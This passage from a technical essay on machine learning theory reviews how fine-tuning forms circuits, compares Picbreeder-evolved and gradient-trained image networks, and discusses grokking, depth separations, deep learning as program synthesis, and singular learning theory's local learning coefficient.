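| Qwen3-1.7B, plus 100 combinations | 6.4%, 45.2% | 18.0%, 48.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, plus 300 combinations | 75.1%, 98.8% | 89.3%, 100% |
| Gemma-3-1B, operations only | 0%, 47.6% | 0%, 50.0% |

All these models performed each operation almost perfectly on its own. Qwen failed to improve without worked combinations because it never produced a correct sequence. Gemma had solved 6 of its 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts, which was enough for it to start improving.

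The update rule explains why. Qu used GRPO, an algorithm that samples a group of answers to each problem and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If every answer is wrong, the differences are all zero and the problem contributes no gradient. With a success rate of 1 in 10,000 and groups of eight, more than 99.9% of groups contain no correct answer and so contribute no gradient. Like the parts of an induction head, a combination needs some initial success before gradient descent can improve it.

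I find this conditional account more convincing than either general claim, although Qu tested it only on small models and an artificial task. But pass@k measures behaviour, so it can't show whether fine-tuning created new mechanisms or adjusted old ones. A model could start solving a problem by using an existing circuit more reliably, or it could develop a new circuit for a problem it could already solve.

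### Telling the possibilities apart in a large model

Intervening on both the base model and the fine-tuned model could distinguish the three possibilities. The table shows the results expected under each possibility in a clear case.

| Test | Strengthened circuit | Small addition | New circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the old circuit from the fine-tuned model | New ability lost | New ability lost | New ability mostly remains |
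| Copy the old circuit's activations from the fine-tuned model into the base model | Base model improves | Little effect | Little effect |
| Look in the base model for the intermediate results behind the new ability | Present but less accurate | Present | Absent |

Real cases will be less clear, because a new circuit can share attention heads with an old one and backup components can hide the effect of removing a component. Failing to find an intermediate result is also weak evidence that it is absent. Some of Qu's models used an operation correctly within a sequence but failed to perform it alone.

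Researchers could test features like those Minder and colleagues found by adding each feature's direction to the base model's activations. If the base model's later layers already respond with a refusal, for example, fine-tuning has probably added a new trigger for an existing response.

Checkpoints saved during fine-tuning would provide further evidence of whether a circuit is new or an old one strengthened. A strengthened circuit should improve from the first steps, because it already affects the output and has a sizeable gradient. A new circuit with several parts that depend on each other should plateau first, while the parts grow. In reinforcement learning, researchers would also have to record how often the model earns a reward, because rare rewards can cause a plateau even when the circuit already exists.

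## One image, two networks: evolved and trained representations compared

A network that draws a single picture is easier to examine than a language model, whose circuits can't be tested on every possible input. It takes a pixel's position as input and outputs that pixel's colour, so running it on every pixel shows everything it does. Plotting one hidden neuron's activation at every pixel likewise shows that neuron's complete behaviour.

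Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) used such networks in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* to compare two ways of arriving at the same function. In their main example, both networks produce the same image of a skull. One evolved on a website where visitors chose the images they liked, and the other was trained by gradient descent to copy the evolved network's image.

### How the two skulls came about

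The website, Picbreeder, showed each visitor 15 images, each drawn by its own small network. The visitor picked one or more as parents. An algorithm called NEAT then produced the next 15 by randomly changing the parents' weights and occasionally adding a neuron or a connection, so networks started small and grew. Visitors had no set target and could publish an image for others to develop further. Among the skull image's ancestors, left-right symmetry appeared first, then a face with eyes and a mouth, and later a skull.

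Each network receives a pixel's x and y coordinates, its distance from the centre and a constant, and outputs hue, saturation and brightness. The neurons use several activation functions, including sine and the bell curve 2e^(−x²) − 1. A neuron that applies the bell curve to x has the same activation at x and −x, so any later neuron that takes input only from it is also symmetric.

The evolved network's wiring is irregular, with connections that skip layers. Kumar and colleagues converted it into a layered network that performs the same computation, adding neurons that only copy a value from one layer to the next. They gave this layered network new random weights and trained it on all 65,536 pixels for 100,000 steps, until its skull looked identical to the evolved one. Since the evolved solution is one possible setting of the trained network's weights, expressive power can't explain any difference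 between the two.

### Neuron pictures and single weights

In the evolved network, the neuron pictures become symmetric in the early layers and stay symmetric. Different neurons correspond to the skull's overall shape, eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, Kumar and colleagues saw an irregular patchwork with a lot of fine detail, and the two halves of the skull did not match until the output layer.

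The evolved network has only 24 distinct neuron pictures, and the trained one has many more. This difference is weaker evidence about organisation than it seems. The 24 pictures are the neurons of the original evolved network, and the layered version adds only copies and unused neurons. Training started with random weights on every connection, so it would probably have produced more distinct pictures even if they were all orderly.

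Most changes to a single weight in the evolved network left a recognisable skull. One weight controlled how far the mouth opened, and another made the skull wink. In the trained network, changing a single weight distorted the picture and usually broke its symmetry. The evolved and trained networks for a butterfly and an apple differed in the same way. One weight in the evolved apple network swung the stem around the top of the fruit, but in the trained network, weights that changed the apple's size also changed its stem.

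A small example shows how two networks can draw the same picture and respond so differently. Suppose brightness should be zero in a central band and rise on both sides of it. Either of these formulas does that:

ReLU(|x| − 0.5)

ReLU(x − 0.5) + ReLU(−x − 0.5)

The two formulas agree at every x. Raising the threshold in the first formula to 0.6 moves both edges of the band, but the second stores a single fact about the picture in two thresholds, so raising one of them moves only one edge.

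Kumar and colleagues call a representation fractured if it handles one regularity in separate pieces, as the second formula does. They call it entangled if properties that should be independent affect each other, such as the size of the apple and its stem. The opposite is a unified factored representation, which captures each regularity once and keeps independent properties under separate control. Kumar and colleagues hypothesise that ordinary training towards a fixed goal tends to produce fractured entangled representations.

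The update rule suggests why this could happen. In the second formula, one threshold changes according to pixels on the right and the other according to pixels on the left. Both can reach 0.5 independently, with the same loss as a shared threshold. Random initial weights also make almost every neuron start out asymmetric. *Defining and Generating Compositional Structure* (2026), which evolves image-drawing networks towards a reward, describes a related risk that a flexible network may memorise pixels if it only has to reproduce one patch of an image.

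### Could the order be hidden?

The trained network might represent symmetry in directions across many neurons rather than in single neurons. In the second formula, the two ReLU neurons produce a symmetric picture only when added together.

Kumar and colleagues checked this in two ways. First, they used principal component analysis to find the perpendicular directions along which a layer's activations vary most. The pictures for these directions looked slightly more orderly than those for single neurons, but far less orderly than the evolved network's. Second, they changed groups of weights in random directions, which is equivalent to randomly rotating the layer and then changing one weight. The evolved network's picture still changed in sensible ways, while the trained network's still broke up. A network trained with only ReLU neurons was similarly disordered, with fine irregular patterns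 that cancelled out in the final output.

These checks make a simple rotation an unlikely explanation, but they cover only some of the possible directions and were judged by eye. A numerical check is also possible, because any neuron picture is the sum of a symmetric part and an antisymmetric part, and rotating a layer does not change the total variance of its antisymmetric parts.

The disorder is also less complete than the skull example suggests. *Are UFOs Real?* (Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with the butterfly image and found that some neurons in the ordinarily trained network captured its symmetry.

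Selection is a more serious concern. Kumar and colleagues studied three images out of the thousands on Picbreeder. They chose which weight changes to illustrate, trying to show both methods at their best while staying representative, and published the rest so that readers can check. But Picbreeder had already selected its networks for the property this test measures. Every new generation came from random changes to the weights, and if such changes ruined a network's picture, visitors would have had little to choose from. The pixel loss does not reward this kind of robustness.

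The weight changes show convincingly that the evolved network tolerates mutation. They are weaker evidence that it would generalise better or learn new pictures more easily, which Kumar and colleagues argue but did not test by training. Sheppard and colleagues cite a forthcoming report by Lehman and Stanley, who both worked on the original comparison, on whether such networks forget less when they learn something new.

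### Evolution, growth or the lack of a goal

The two skull networks differ in how their weights changed, whether their wiring grew, and whether there was a fixed target. Kumar and colleagues say they don't know how much each difference matters. They suspect that the lack of a target matters more than NEAT, based on a 2011 study by Woolley and Stanley that used NEAT to evolve networks towards Picbreeder images as fixed targets. Those networks ended up with many more neurons and connections than the originals. This gives the suspicion some support, but a large network is not necessarily disorganised.

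The evidence on wiring is mixed. When Kumar and colleagues ran gradient descent on the original evolved wiring, all three runs got stuck in poor solutions. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept the weights of exactly 0 and 1, which encode the wiring, and randomised the rest. With suitable settings, the Adam optimiser then produced partly symmetric neuron pictures. The result was fragile, and training never reached the evolved solution, but it shows that wiring can account for some of the difference.

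Do and colleagues also made a densely connected network somewhat more orderly after training it. They removed one of any two neurons in a layer that had nearly the same picture, retrained the network, and repeated the process. One network shrank from 5,477 weights to 343, and its remaining neuron pictures became clearer and more symmetric.

A network's score is the share of its nonzero weights that can be changed, one at a time, so that the picture is still identified by a vision-language model as showing the same object. Networks pruned to the same number of weights by three standard methods scored zero, while those pruned by removing similar neurons always scored above zero. A score of exactly zero is hard to interpret, because a network that draws the object badly before any weight is changed would also score zero. The score also peaked at a different number of layers for each of the three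 Picbreeder images.

Do and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that these results occur because orderly solutions become a vanishing share of all good solutions as layers get wider. Their formula supports this only for three or more layers, since with two layers it approaches 1. Their explanation of the best architecture also requires the share to be high in some cases, but the formula can't show this because it gives only an upper bound.

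*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) describes a rebuilt Picbreeder in which vision-language models, mostly from Google's Gemini family, replace the human visitors. This version keeps the random changes and the growing networks. One run produced a rough skull. Changing that network's weights one at a time altered the picture fairly smoothly and mostly left a skull, unlike in the network trained by gradient descent. But Earle and colleagues found no weight that neatly opened a mouth or closed an eye, so this network falls between the original Picbreeder network and the trained one.

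This suggests that human taste isn't necessary for a robust picture, though it may help to separate the controls. The result doesn't distinguish the effect of evolution from that of growth, because both were still present. The search also had a goal, since the models were instructed to evolve images that resembled familiar objects. Earle and colleagues add that the two skulls look different, which could affect the comparison. A cleaner experiment would grow a network step by step while gradient descent trains it on the finished skull, and compare it with one trained on the skull's ancestors in order.

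### Unified factored organizers

Sheppard and colleagues left the wiring alone and changed the loss. Their method adds a second network, a unified factored organizer, which is an autoencoder that tries to compress the first network's activations and rebuild them. The first network then minimises

loss on the task + λ × the autoencoder's reconstruction error

where λ sets the strength of the second term. In one version, the autoencoder receives a neuron's whole picture, all 65,536 values, and has to squeeze it into two numbers. In another, it receives the activations of a whole layer at one pixel and squeezes them into four. Each neuron's activations are first rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1, so the network can't reduce the error just by shrinking them.

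In each training step, the first network updates its weights while the autoencoder stays fixed. The autoencoder then updates its own weights, using only the activations it already reconstructs best. If it trained on all the activations, it would gradually adapt to irregular patterns and stop penalising them.

The shared autoencoder links neurons that would otherwise affect each other only through the output error. Patterns that are common in the network become easy to reconstruct, which pushes each neuron towards patterns that other neurons already have, even when the output is correct.

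On the butterfly, both versions produced more symmetric neuron pictures than ordinary training. The whole-picture version produced many near-copies of a few regular patterns, and the other produced many neurons that emphasised the butterfly's outline. Both networks drew the small body slightly less accurately. Results varied with the random seed, and poor settings led to much worse drawings.

I would call these networks more regular, but not unified. Many near-copies of a pattern are still separate pieces, and Do and colleagues obtained clearer networks by removing such copies. Sheppard and colleagues also judged the butterflies by their neuron pictures and did not repeat the test of changing single weights.

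### Organizers and grokking

Sheppard and colleagues ran a numerical test on grokking, or delayed generalisation. They trained a two-layer transformer on half of the 9,312 problems in division modulo 97, using eight random seeds. With weight decay alone, the median run took 98,000 steps to reach 99% accuracy on the other half. The table shows the median steps with an organizer added. The two controls are an organizer that learns from all activations and one that keeps its random initial weights.

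| What the organizer compresses | Learns from the best-fitting activations | Learns from all activations | Keeps random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attention connection, across problems | 8,000 | 38,000 | 1 of 8 runs succeeded |
| All of a layer's attention weights, one problem | 13,000 | 41,000 | 33,000 |
| One neuron, across problems | 48,000 | 79,000 | 92,000 |
| All of a layer's neurons, one problem | 31,000 | 59,000 | 41,000 |

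The best version was about 12 times as fast as weight decay alone. Without weight decay, the median fell from 1,255,000 steps to 11,000, a factor of about 114, though two of the eight runs never generalised. The version that compresses single neurons worked in only one of eight runs without weight decay.

In the controls, even a random organizer makes the transformer generalise 2.4 to 3 times as fast when it compresses a whole layer, so part of the gain comes from forcing activations into a few dimensions. Learning which patterns are regular adds to this gain, and in every case, learning only from the best-fitting activations worked better than learning from all of them.

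But the factor of 12 depends on the baseline. Sheppard and colleagues tuned the organizers by trial and error but fixed weight decay at 0.03, which they considered high by normal standards. Stronger weight decay shortened the delay about sevenfold in the earlier experiments on modular addition and multiplication, so a better-tuned baseline could reduce the advantage considerably.

Faster grokking also doesn't show that the transformer learned a unified representation. Prieto and colleagues eliminated the delay on similar tasks without penalizing irregular activations. Sheppard and colleagues did not identify the algorithm inside their transformers, so the organizer may help the network reach the usual algorithm sooner without making it more orderly.

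The organizer versions differ greatly in size. Based on the reported layer sizes, the fastest has about 2.4 million weights, roughly six times as many as the transformer. It also needs a fixed slot for every possible problem, which is impossible for ordinary text. The version that compresses a layer's attention weights for one problem at a time needs only about 400 weights and is still 7.5 times as fast as weight decay alone. It looks like the better candidate for larger models, but it too relies on every problem having the same length and format.

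### The distance to a language model

Kumar and colleagues suspect that large language models are fractured too, even when they answer well. Their behavioural examples come from older models. GPT-3 added up pencils, pens and erasers correctly in all three trials, but failed every time with chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 no longer made this mistake. In 2025, GPT-4o could replace every other number in a list but not every other word in a sentence.

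Such failures are consistent with separate mechanisms for similar tasks, but they have other explanations. A model could use one mechanism for both lists and still change extra words to keep the sentence grammatical. Evidence from inside models is more persuasive. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Nikankin and colleagues, who found that language models do arithmetic with a collection of rules, each applying only to certain numbers.

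Other internal evidence points towards reuse, such as the features that BLOOM came to share across languages. Recent findings that most neurons are readable don't establish reuse, because a model's neurons could all be readable even if each handled only a small fragment of a task.

The skull network is also under much less pressure to reuse anything. Its training covers every input it will ever receive, and it has thousands of weights for a single picture. A language model has to predict text it has never seen, with too few weights to store a separate mechanism for every context. The skull network is good evidence that a low loss doesn't guarantee reuse, but we can't infer from it how much reuse to expect in a language model.

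Kumar and colleagues propose training one network on two, four, eight or many more skulls to see whether it begins to represent symmetry internally. Do and colleagues tried a small version with three targets in one network and found that the orderly features disappeared even after pruning. Three pictures may be far too few for a network to benefit from sharing features across them, so the experiment with many skulls is still worth running.

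## What networks can express and what training can reach

Gradient descent did not find the orderly version of the skull network, although the trained network could have represented it. To explain such cases, we need to know what a network of realistic size can represent, and how training selects one function and one implementation of it from that range.

### Universal approximation and its cost

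The universal approximation theorem guarantees that two-layer networks can approximate any continuous function f. Suppose the activation function σ is continuous and not a polynomial, the inputs come from a closed and bounded region, and ε is any positive number. Then some choice of m and of the weights makes

a₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + aₘσ(wₘ·x + bₘ)

differ from f(x) by less than ε at every x in the region.

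The weakness is that m has no upper limit, and for arbitrary functions it has to be enormous. Dividing each of d input axes into 10 intervals gives 10^d cells. If every cell contains a smooth bump that points either up or down, there are 2^(10^d) possible functions. A network with N parameters of 32 bits each has at most 2^(32N) settings, so it needs at least 10^d/32 parameters to represent them all. That is 32 parameters for three inputs and about 310 million for ten. For an image with a million pixels, the required number has about a million digits.

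Smoother functions need fewer parameters, but the number still grows exponentially with the number of inputs, d. DeVore, Howard and Micchelli proved in 1989 that reaching error ε takes at least on the order of ε^(−d/r) parameters, where r measures how smooth the functions are, if the parameters vary continuously with the target function. For ε = 0.1 and r = 2, ε^(−d/r) is 100,000 for ten inputs and 10^50 for a hundred. Real networks classify images well with millions of parameters, so the functions they learn must belong to a much smaller, structured class.

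### Gates and folds

One such class contains the functions that an efficient program can compute. A Boolean circuit consists of simple gates, each combining one or two bits. If the bits are 0 and 1, ReLU neurons can imitate the gates:

NOT x = 1 − x

x AND y = ReLU(x + y − 1)

x XOR y = ReLU(x + y) − 2ReLU(x + y − 1)

XOR gives 1 if exactly one of its two input bits is 1. Each gate can be built from at most two neurons, and further neurons can copy bits past layers that don't use them. A circuit of polynomial size (one whose number of gates grows as a fixed power of the number of inputs) can therefore be turned into a network of polynomial size. For inputs of a fixed length, any polynomial-time algorithm can be written as such a circuit.

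A network can compute the parity of 64 bits with 126 neurons in six layers, which implement a tree of 63 XOR gates. A lookup table would need 1.8 × 10^19 entries. But if the 64 relevant bits are an unknown subset of 128 input bits, gradient descent has practically no chance of finding the weights for those neurons, for the reasons given in the section on parity functions.

Depth can also save an exponential number of neurons. Two ReLU neurons can compute

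T(x) = 2ReLU(x) − 4ReLU(x − ½)

which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to ½ and falls back to 0 as x goes from ½ to 1. T folds the interval in half, so 0.3 and 0.7 both become 0.6. A second layer turns 0.6 into 0.8, and a third turns 0.8 into 0.4. Whatever the later layers do at 0.6 happens at both 0.3 and 0.7, so each extra fold doubles the number of teeth in the resulting sawtooth. With only one hidden layer, each ReLU neuron adds at most one kink, so m neurons give at most m + 1 straight pieces.

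| Folds | Straight pieces | Neurons, one fold per layer | Neurons, one hidden layer (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 6 | 7 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 20 | 1,023 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 40 | 1,048,575 |

Allowing a small error hardly helps the shallow network, because a function with far fewer pieces misses most of the teeth. Theorists call such results depth separations.

A deep sawtooth network is easy to write down but sensitive to small errors. In the network with ten folds, the last nine multiply an error of 0.001 in the first layer's output by 512, to about half the height of a tooth. The output doesn't resemble the target until the early layers are almost exactly right, so gradient descent from random weights is unlikely to find this network.

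### The random-label experiment

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues showed in 2017 that expressive power also fails to explain why networks generalise. They trained standard image classifiers on CIFAR-10, then repeated the training with every label replaced by a random one. The networks fitted the random labels with almost no training error, but could do no better than chance on new images because the labels had no relation to the images.

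Random labels for 50,000 images in ten classes contain about 166,000 bits of information, which a network with a million parameters can easily store. So the networks could also have memorised the correct labels without learning anything useful about the images. Classical theory links a model's risk of generalising badly to the range of functions it can fit, but that range was the same whether the labels were random or correct. Louis (2025), in *Inductive bias and feature-learning, two challenges understanding DNNs*, uses the experiment to ask why networks learn instead of just memorising.

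The amount of feature learning doesn't settle this either, since training was about equally rich on shuffled and correct labels in tests by Nam and colleagues.

### Training as program synthesis

Furman argued in *Deep learning as program synthesis* (January 2026) that networks generalise because training searches for simple programs that explain the data. The theoretical ideal of such a search is Solomonoff induction, which dates from the 1960s. It starts with every possible program and gives shorter ones more weight, with each extra bit of length halving a program's initial probability. It then discards the programs that don't fit the data. No computer can carry this out, because there are infinitely many programs and no general way to tell which of them will ever finish. Furman hypothesises that gradient descent achieves something similar with a practical amount of computation.

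Furman uses "program" to mean a solution composed of simple pieces, each of which operates on only a few inputs. If a single piece could take in all the inputs, it could be a lookup table. His claim concerns what training adds, since every network is already a program in the trivial sense that a computer can run it. He compares the architecture to a programmable chip, a generic grid of logic components that an engineer configures into a specific circuit. The weights are the configuration. All configurations have the same length, but the circuits they produce differ greatly in complexity.

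A weaker and much less controversial form of the idea appears in *Can you train a neural network using an SMT solver?*, which treats a model as an unfinished program and training as filling its gaps with weights. This is true of any model, including a straight line fitted to some points. Furman adds that training favours simple programs and searches a class general enough to contain almost any efficient program. He doesn't claim to be the first to think so. In *Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?*, Lucius also describes fitting a big function with a local method as a crude approximation of Solomonoff induction, under some assumptions and with "a lot of hand waving".

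### Vision circuits and other evidence

Furman's most direct evidence comes from networks that researchers have reverse-engineered. One uses the trigonometric algorithm for modular addition. Another is InceptionV1, the image classifier that Cammarata later retrained. Olah and colleagues (2020) looked for the images that most strongly activated its neurons. Neurons in early layers responded to edges, textures and changes of colour, those in later layers to curves and corners, and those in still later layers to eyes, wheels and windows.

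They then traced the weights between layers. A neuron for dog heads receives input from neurons for eyes, snouts, fur and tongues. A neuron for cars combines detectors for windows, car bodies and wheels, each in the expected part of the picture. The edge detectors that help the network find wheels also help it find faces and buildings. This is good evidence that a network trained on photographs combines and reuses simpler features, but it covers only selected pathways, and Cammarata found the network's last layer mostly unreadable.

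Furman's remaining evidence is indirect. Correct labels have a short explanation in terms of what cats and dogs look like, while random labels require a long list of exceptions. A learner biased towards short programs would therefore generalise from correct labels and memorise random ones, as the networks did. Depth separations are also indirect evidence, because the functions that benefit most from depth are the ones a program would compute step by step.

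Furman also points out that networks with different architectures and random seeds learn similar representations, as if they all converged on the same few good programs. Simon and colleagues report the same trend, including growing similarity between vision and language models as they improve. But they cite 2026 work showing that the apparent convergence depends heavily on how researchers measure similarity.

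Researchers have not found clean circuits like these in most networks. Furman replies that they may be using the wrong tools, and cites a study that applied methods from neuroscience to the processor of an old games console. The methods revealed little about how the processor worked, although it was plainly running programs. That is a fair warning, but it makes the hypothesis hard to test. If an unreadable network may be running a program in an unfamiliar form, we need a definition of "program" that some networks could fail to meet. The trained skull network would be a useful test case for this definition.

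### What is missing from the hypothesis

Furman himself identifies the lack of a definition as one of two main gaps. Programs are discrete, and changing a single operation can change everything a program does. But weights are continuous, so if we move them gradually from implementing program A to implementing program B, the network's behaviour also changes gradually, and there is no obvious point at which A becomes B.

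The other gap is explaining how local steps could find a good program. Even the most efficient versions of Solomonoff induction take exponential time, and gradient descent uses only information about the immediate neighbourhood of the current weights. Furman separates the loss into two stages: the map from weights to a function, and the measure of how far that function is from the target. The second stage is simple and the same for models that learn badly, such as polynomials, so he infers that the explanation must lie mainly in the first.

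Furman then speculates that programs with shared parts lie close together in weight space, and that simpler programs lie on the way to more complex ones. If so, gradient descent could build a program in stages without searching through all the alternatives. He acknowledges that this is imprecise and that the argument for ignoring other details of the optimiser isn't conclusive.

### Objections and replies

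One commenter on the essay objected that a network is already a program, so Furman must mean that training finds simple functions. On this view, a lookup table and a trigonometric algorithm generalise equally well if they give the same answers. Furman replied that gradient descent is sensitive to a level between weights and functions, which he calls the effective program. Two networks can compute the same function and still respond differently to further training.

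The two-weight linear network shows that he is right about this. Weights of 1 and 1 and weights of 10 and 0.1 both multiply the input by 1. When the target changes, the output of a network with weights a and b responds at a rate proportional to a² + b², which is 2 for the first pair and about 100 for the second. But the example doesn't show that gradient descent favours the simpler implementation. In the same exchange, Furman agreed that a bias towards simplicity isn't enough to explain good generalisation, because real tasks must also have simple solutions.

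A researcher trained in program synthesis saw little in the essay beyond the familiar idea that programs are complicated curves. Furman answered that the surprising claim is the converse, that fitting a curve can be a search over programs. Fitting with polynomials or a kernel method isn't such a search, because someone has chosen a narrow class of functions in advance. The researcher then asked whether anyone still doubted that networks find compositional solutions, and Furman thought that many machine learning researchers did.

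Another commenter raised cases where a short program exists but training fails to find it. One was sparse parity. The commenter also recalled an experiment in which a network had to compute the XOR of several simple image classifications. Training stopped working at about four images, but with additional targets for the individual classifications, it worked for up to 20.

Furman agreed that gradient descent differs here from a Bayesian learner, which assigns a probability to every hypothesis and updates these probabilities as data arrive. His own example was a pseudorandom function, a short program that uses a secret key to produce outputs that look random. If the key has 128 bits and each example reveals one output bit, about 140 examples almost always leave only one possible key, which a Bayesian learner with unlimited computing power would find. Gradient descent runs in polynomial time,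 so if it could learn such functions, it could break the cryptography that relies on them.

These examples limit the hypothesis considerably, because they show that a function can have a short program and still not be learnable. A further comment suggested that program length isn't the only thing that affects generalisation either, since architecture and training on altered copies of the images also affect it.

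### Degenerate directions and the local learning coefficient

Furman looks to singular learning theory to fill the gaps. Watanabe developed this branch of Bayesian statistics for models in which different parameters can give the same function. The theory centres on degenerate directions, along which small changes in the weights don't change the function, at least to first order. For example, if a neuron's outgoing weight is exactly zero, its incoming weights have no effect, and the network is equivalent to one without that neuron. A continuous change in one weight can therefore remove a discrete part of the network, which suggests how a program could exist in a continuous space.

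Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, introduced a measure of how degenerate a solution is. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks,

V(ε) is proportional to ε^λ

apart from a possible logarithmic factor. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. For an ordinary bowl-shaped minimum, it is half the number of parameters. A smaller λ means that more of the surrounding settings work almost as well, and in that sense the solution is simpler. Halving a small tolerance ε takes λ more bits of precision in the weights.

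Lau and colleagues illustrate this with two loss functions of two parameters. The loss w₁² + w₂² is an ordinary bowl with λ = 1. The loss w₁²w₂⁴ is zero along both axes and very flat around them, which gives λ = ¼. The table shows how much of the square from −1 to 1 in both parameters has a loss below ε.

| ε | w₁² + w₂² | w₁²w₂⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.0079% | 19% |
| 10⁻⁸ | 0.00000079% | 2.0% |

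Making the tolerance 10,000 times stricter shrinks the first region 10,000-fold and the second only about tenfold.

For a Bayesian learner with n examples, the probability of ending up near a given solution depends mainly on its free energy,

n × loss + λ × ln n

and the solution with the lowest free energy is the most probable. Suppose solution A has a loss of 0.50 and λ = 10, while solution B has a loss of 0.45 and λ = 40. With 1,000 examples, A's free energy is 569 and B's is 726, so A is far more probable. With 10,000 examples, A has 5,092 and B has 4,868. The balance tips at about 5,100 examples, and it tips quickly. If we ignore smaller terms, the odds go from more than 2,000 to 1 for A at 4,950 examples to more than 2,000 to 1 for B at 5,300. The theory therefore predicts sudden jumps from simple, inaccurate solutions to complex, accurate ones.

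Nobody can compute λ exactly for most networks. Lau and colleagues estimate it by letting the weights move randomly near a solution and measuring how much the loss rises on average. The estimates were accurate in deep linear networks with up to 100 million parameters, where the true values are known. For the image classifier ResNet18, the estimates were lower with higher learning rates, smaller batches or more momentum. Test accuracy rose as the estimated λ fell, although the training loss reached zero in most runs. The true values for ResNet18 are unknown, so only comparisons between similar runs are meaningful.

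The definition also applies only at a minimum, and a network in training usually isn't at one. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) directly estimates the volume of nearby parameter settings that keep the network's outputs almost the same, which works whether or not the loss is at a minimum.

### Opposing staircases

*Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) describes how researchers usually test the theory. They treat training as idealised Bayesian learning, derive predictions about its stages, and check those predictions in real networks. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to an agent that learns to reach cheese on a grid. The cheese was in the top left corner in about a third of the training episodes and in a random place in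 the others.

The agent first learned to move up and left with equal probability, wherever the cheese was. It then learned to head for the top left region, passing through the cheese on the way if possible. Finally it learned to go straight to the cheese. At each transition, regret (the gap between the agent's average reward and the best possible average) fell sharply and the estimated learning coefficient rose sharply. Elliott and colleagues call this pattern "opposing staircases". Earlier experiments had found the same pattern in the toy model of superposition. In small transformers, the coefficient changes at the stages in which in-context learning develops.

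These results fit the theory well, but the stages alone are weak support for it. Deep linear networks also learn in stages, and gradient flow explains those stages without reference to probability or volume. Each stage adds a component, so a measure of complexity should rise when the loss drops. Predicting a transition would be a more demanding test. According to Barez and colleagues, researchers have so far matched changes in the coefficient to known events only after training, and nobody has used it to predict one.

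### From Bayesian learning to gradient descent

As in Lavie and colleagues' theory of attention, the predicted jumps come with more examples, not more training steps. Elliott and colleagues call the link to ordinary training conjectural. Gradient descent also starts each step from the network's current weights, so what the network has already learned affects what it can learn next. This doesn't apply to a Bayesian learner, which considers all weight settings at once.

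Degenerate regions could attract both Bayesian learners and gradient descent, but for different reasons. They contain more volume, which matters to a Bayesian learner, while Furman argues that gradient descent has trouble leaving them because the gradient along a degenerate direction is zero. He thinks there is a good chance that the Bayesian account provides about 80% of the explanation. He also warns that the argument would be circular unless someone shows that the solutions the theory favours, those with a low learning coefficient, correspond to simple programs.

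Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, tried to derive the connection for stochastic gradient descent. They model the weights late in training as particles spreading through a porous material, where the learning coefficient describes the shape of the pores. In small networks, the weights at first moved faster than in an ordinary random walk and later more slowly, as they would in such a material. The weights eventually settle into a distribution proportional to

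exp(−γ × loss / D)

where γ is a constant and D measures how easily the weights spread. This resembles the Bayesian distribution, except that it gives less weight to regions training can't easily reach.

The derivation assumes large batches, weights near a point where the gradient vanishes, and a learning coefficient that is roughly constant in that region. The last assumption tends to fail at transitions between stages. The result therefore helps justify the Bayesian picture within a stage, but it doesn't explain the transitions, which matter most for how circuits form.

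### The optimiser, the architecture or the data

A competing explanation is based on the finite size of gradient descent's steps. On the loss ½hw², one step multiplies w by 1 − ηh, where h is the curvature and η the learning rate. With η = 0.1, a curvature of 19 gives a factor of −0.9, so w oscillates and shrinks, while a curvature of 21 gives −1.1, so the oscillations grow. They start to grow when the curvature exceeds 2/η, which is 20 here. Simon and colleagues describe how the curvature of real networks tends to rise during training until it reaches this threshold and then stays near it, because growing oscillations push the weights towards flatter regions.

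They report that for several optimisers, gradient flow with an added penalty on curvature closely reproduces whole training runs on realistic networks, provided every step uses all the data. That penalty could explain, without a Bayesian argument, why higher learning rates gave ResNet18 a lower learning coefficient. Simon and colleagues list the penalty's effect on what networks learn as an open question. Furman instead tentatively attributes the preference for simple solutions to the shape of the loss, not to noise in the optimiser.

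Fink (2026) instead credits the architecture, proving that repeatedly applying simple logic in a globally connected system produces an exponential bias towards simple functions. For example, if we draw two functions at random from the 16 possible functions of two bits and combine their outputs with AND, OR, NAND or NOR, also chosen at random, the result is constant 32% of the time, compared with 12.5% if all 16 functions were equally likely. It is XOR only 3.5% of the time, instead of 6.25%. Each further round makes constant functions more likely. This bias is present before any training, and it fits Furman's view that the map from weights to functions is what matters.

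The structure of the data must also be part of the answer, since the two runs in the random-label experiment differed only in their labels. Simon and colleagues cite the no-free-lunch theorem, by which no learning method can generalise on completely arbitrary data. They point to regularities shared by many kinds of natural data, such as word frequencies that follow a power law and objects composed of parts.

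*Stagewise and interpretable emergence of inside-outside computation in Transformer-based language models* (2026) shows how such structure can determine the stages of training. The experiments trained GPT-2-style transformers on artificial sentences generated by a hierarchy of rules. The models first learned to predict the last symbol from the two before it. In the simplest version of the task, the loss at this stage is about ln(vf), where v is the number of symbols and f is the fraction of them that fit the previous two. With 32 symbols of which an eighth fit, that would be ln 4, or about 1.39. The loss then fell in further steps as the models learned the rules for larger and larger parts of the sentence.

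Natural data may suit gradient descent both because it has a short description and because it contains intermediate steps like these. The staircase functions from the section on parity take longer to write down than their longest product alone, yet networks learn them much faster. The XOR of image classifications also became learnable when the training data included targets for its parts. The complexity of the final solution can't explain either case on its own. A theory of learnability would also have to account for whether partial solutions already reduce the loss. Furman's speculation about paths between programs allows for this condition but does not yet define it.
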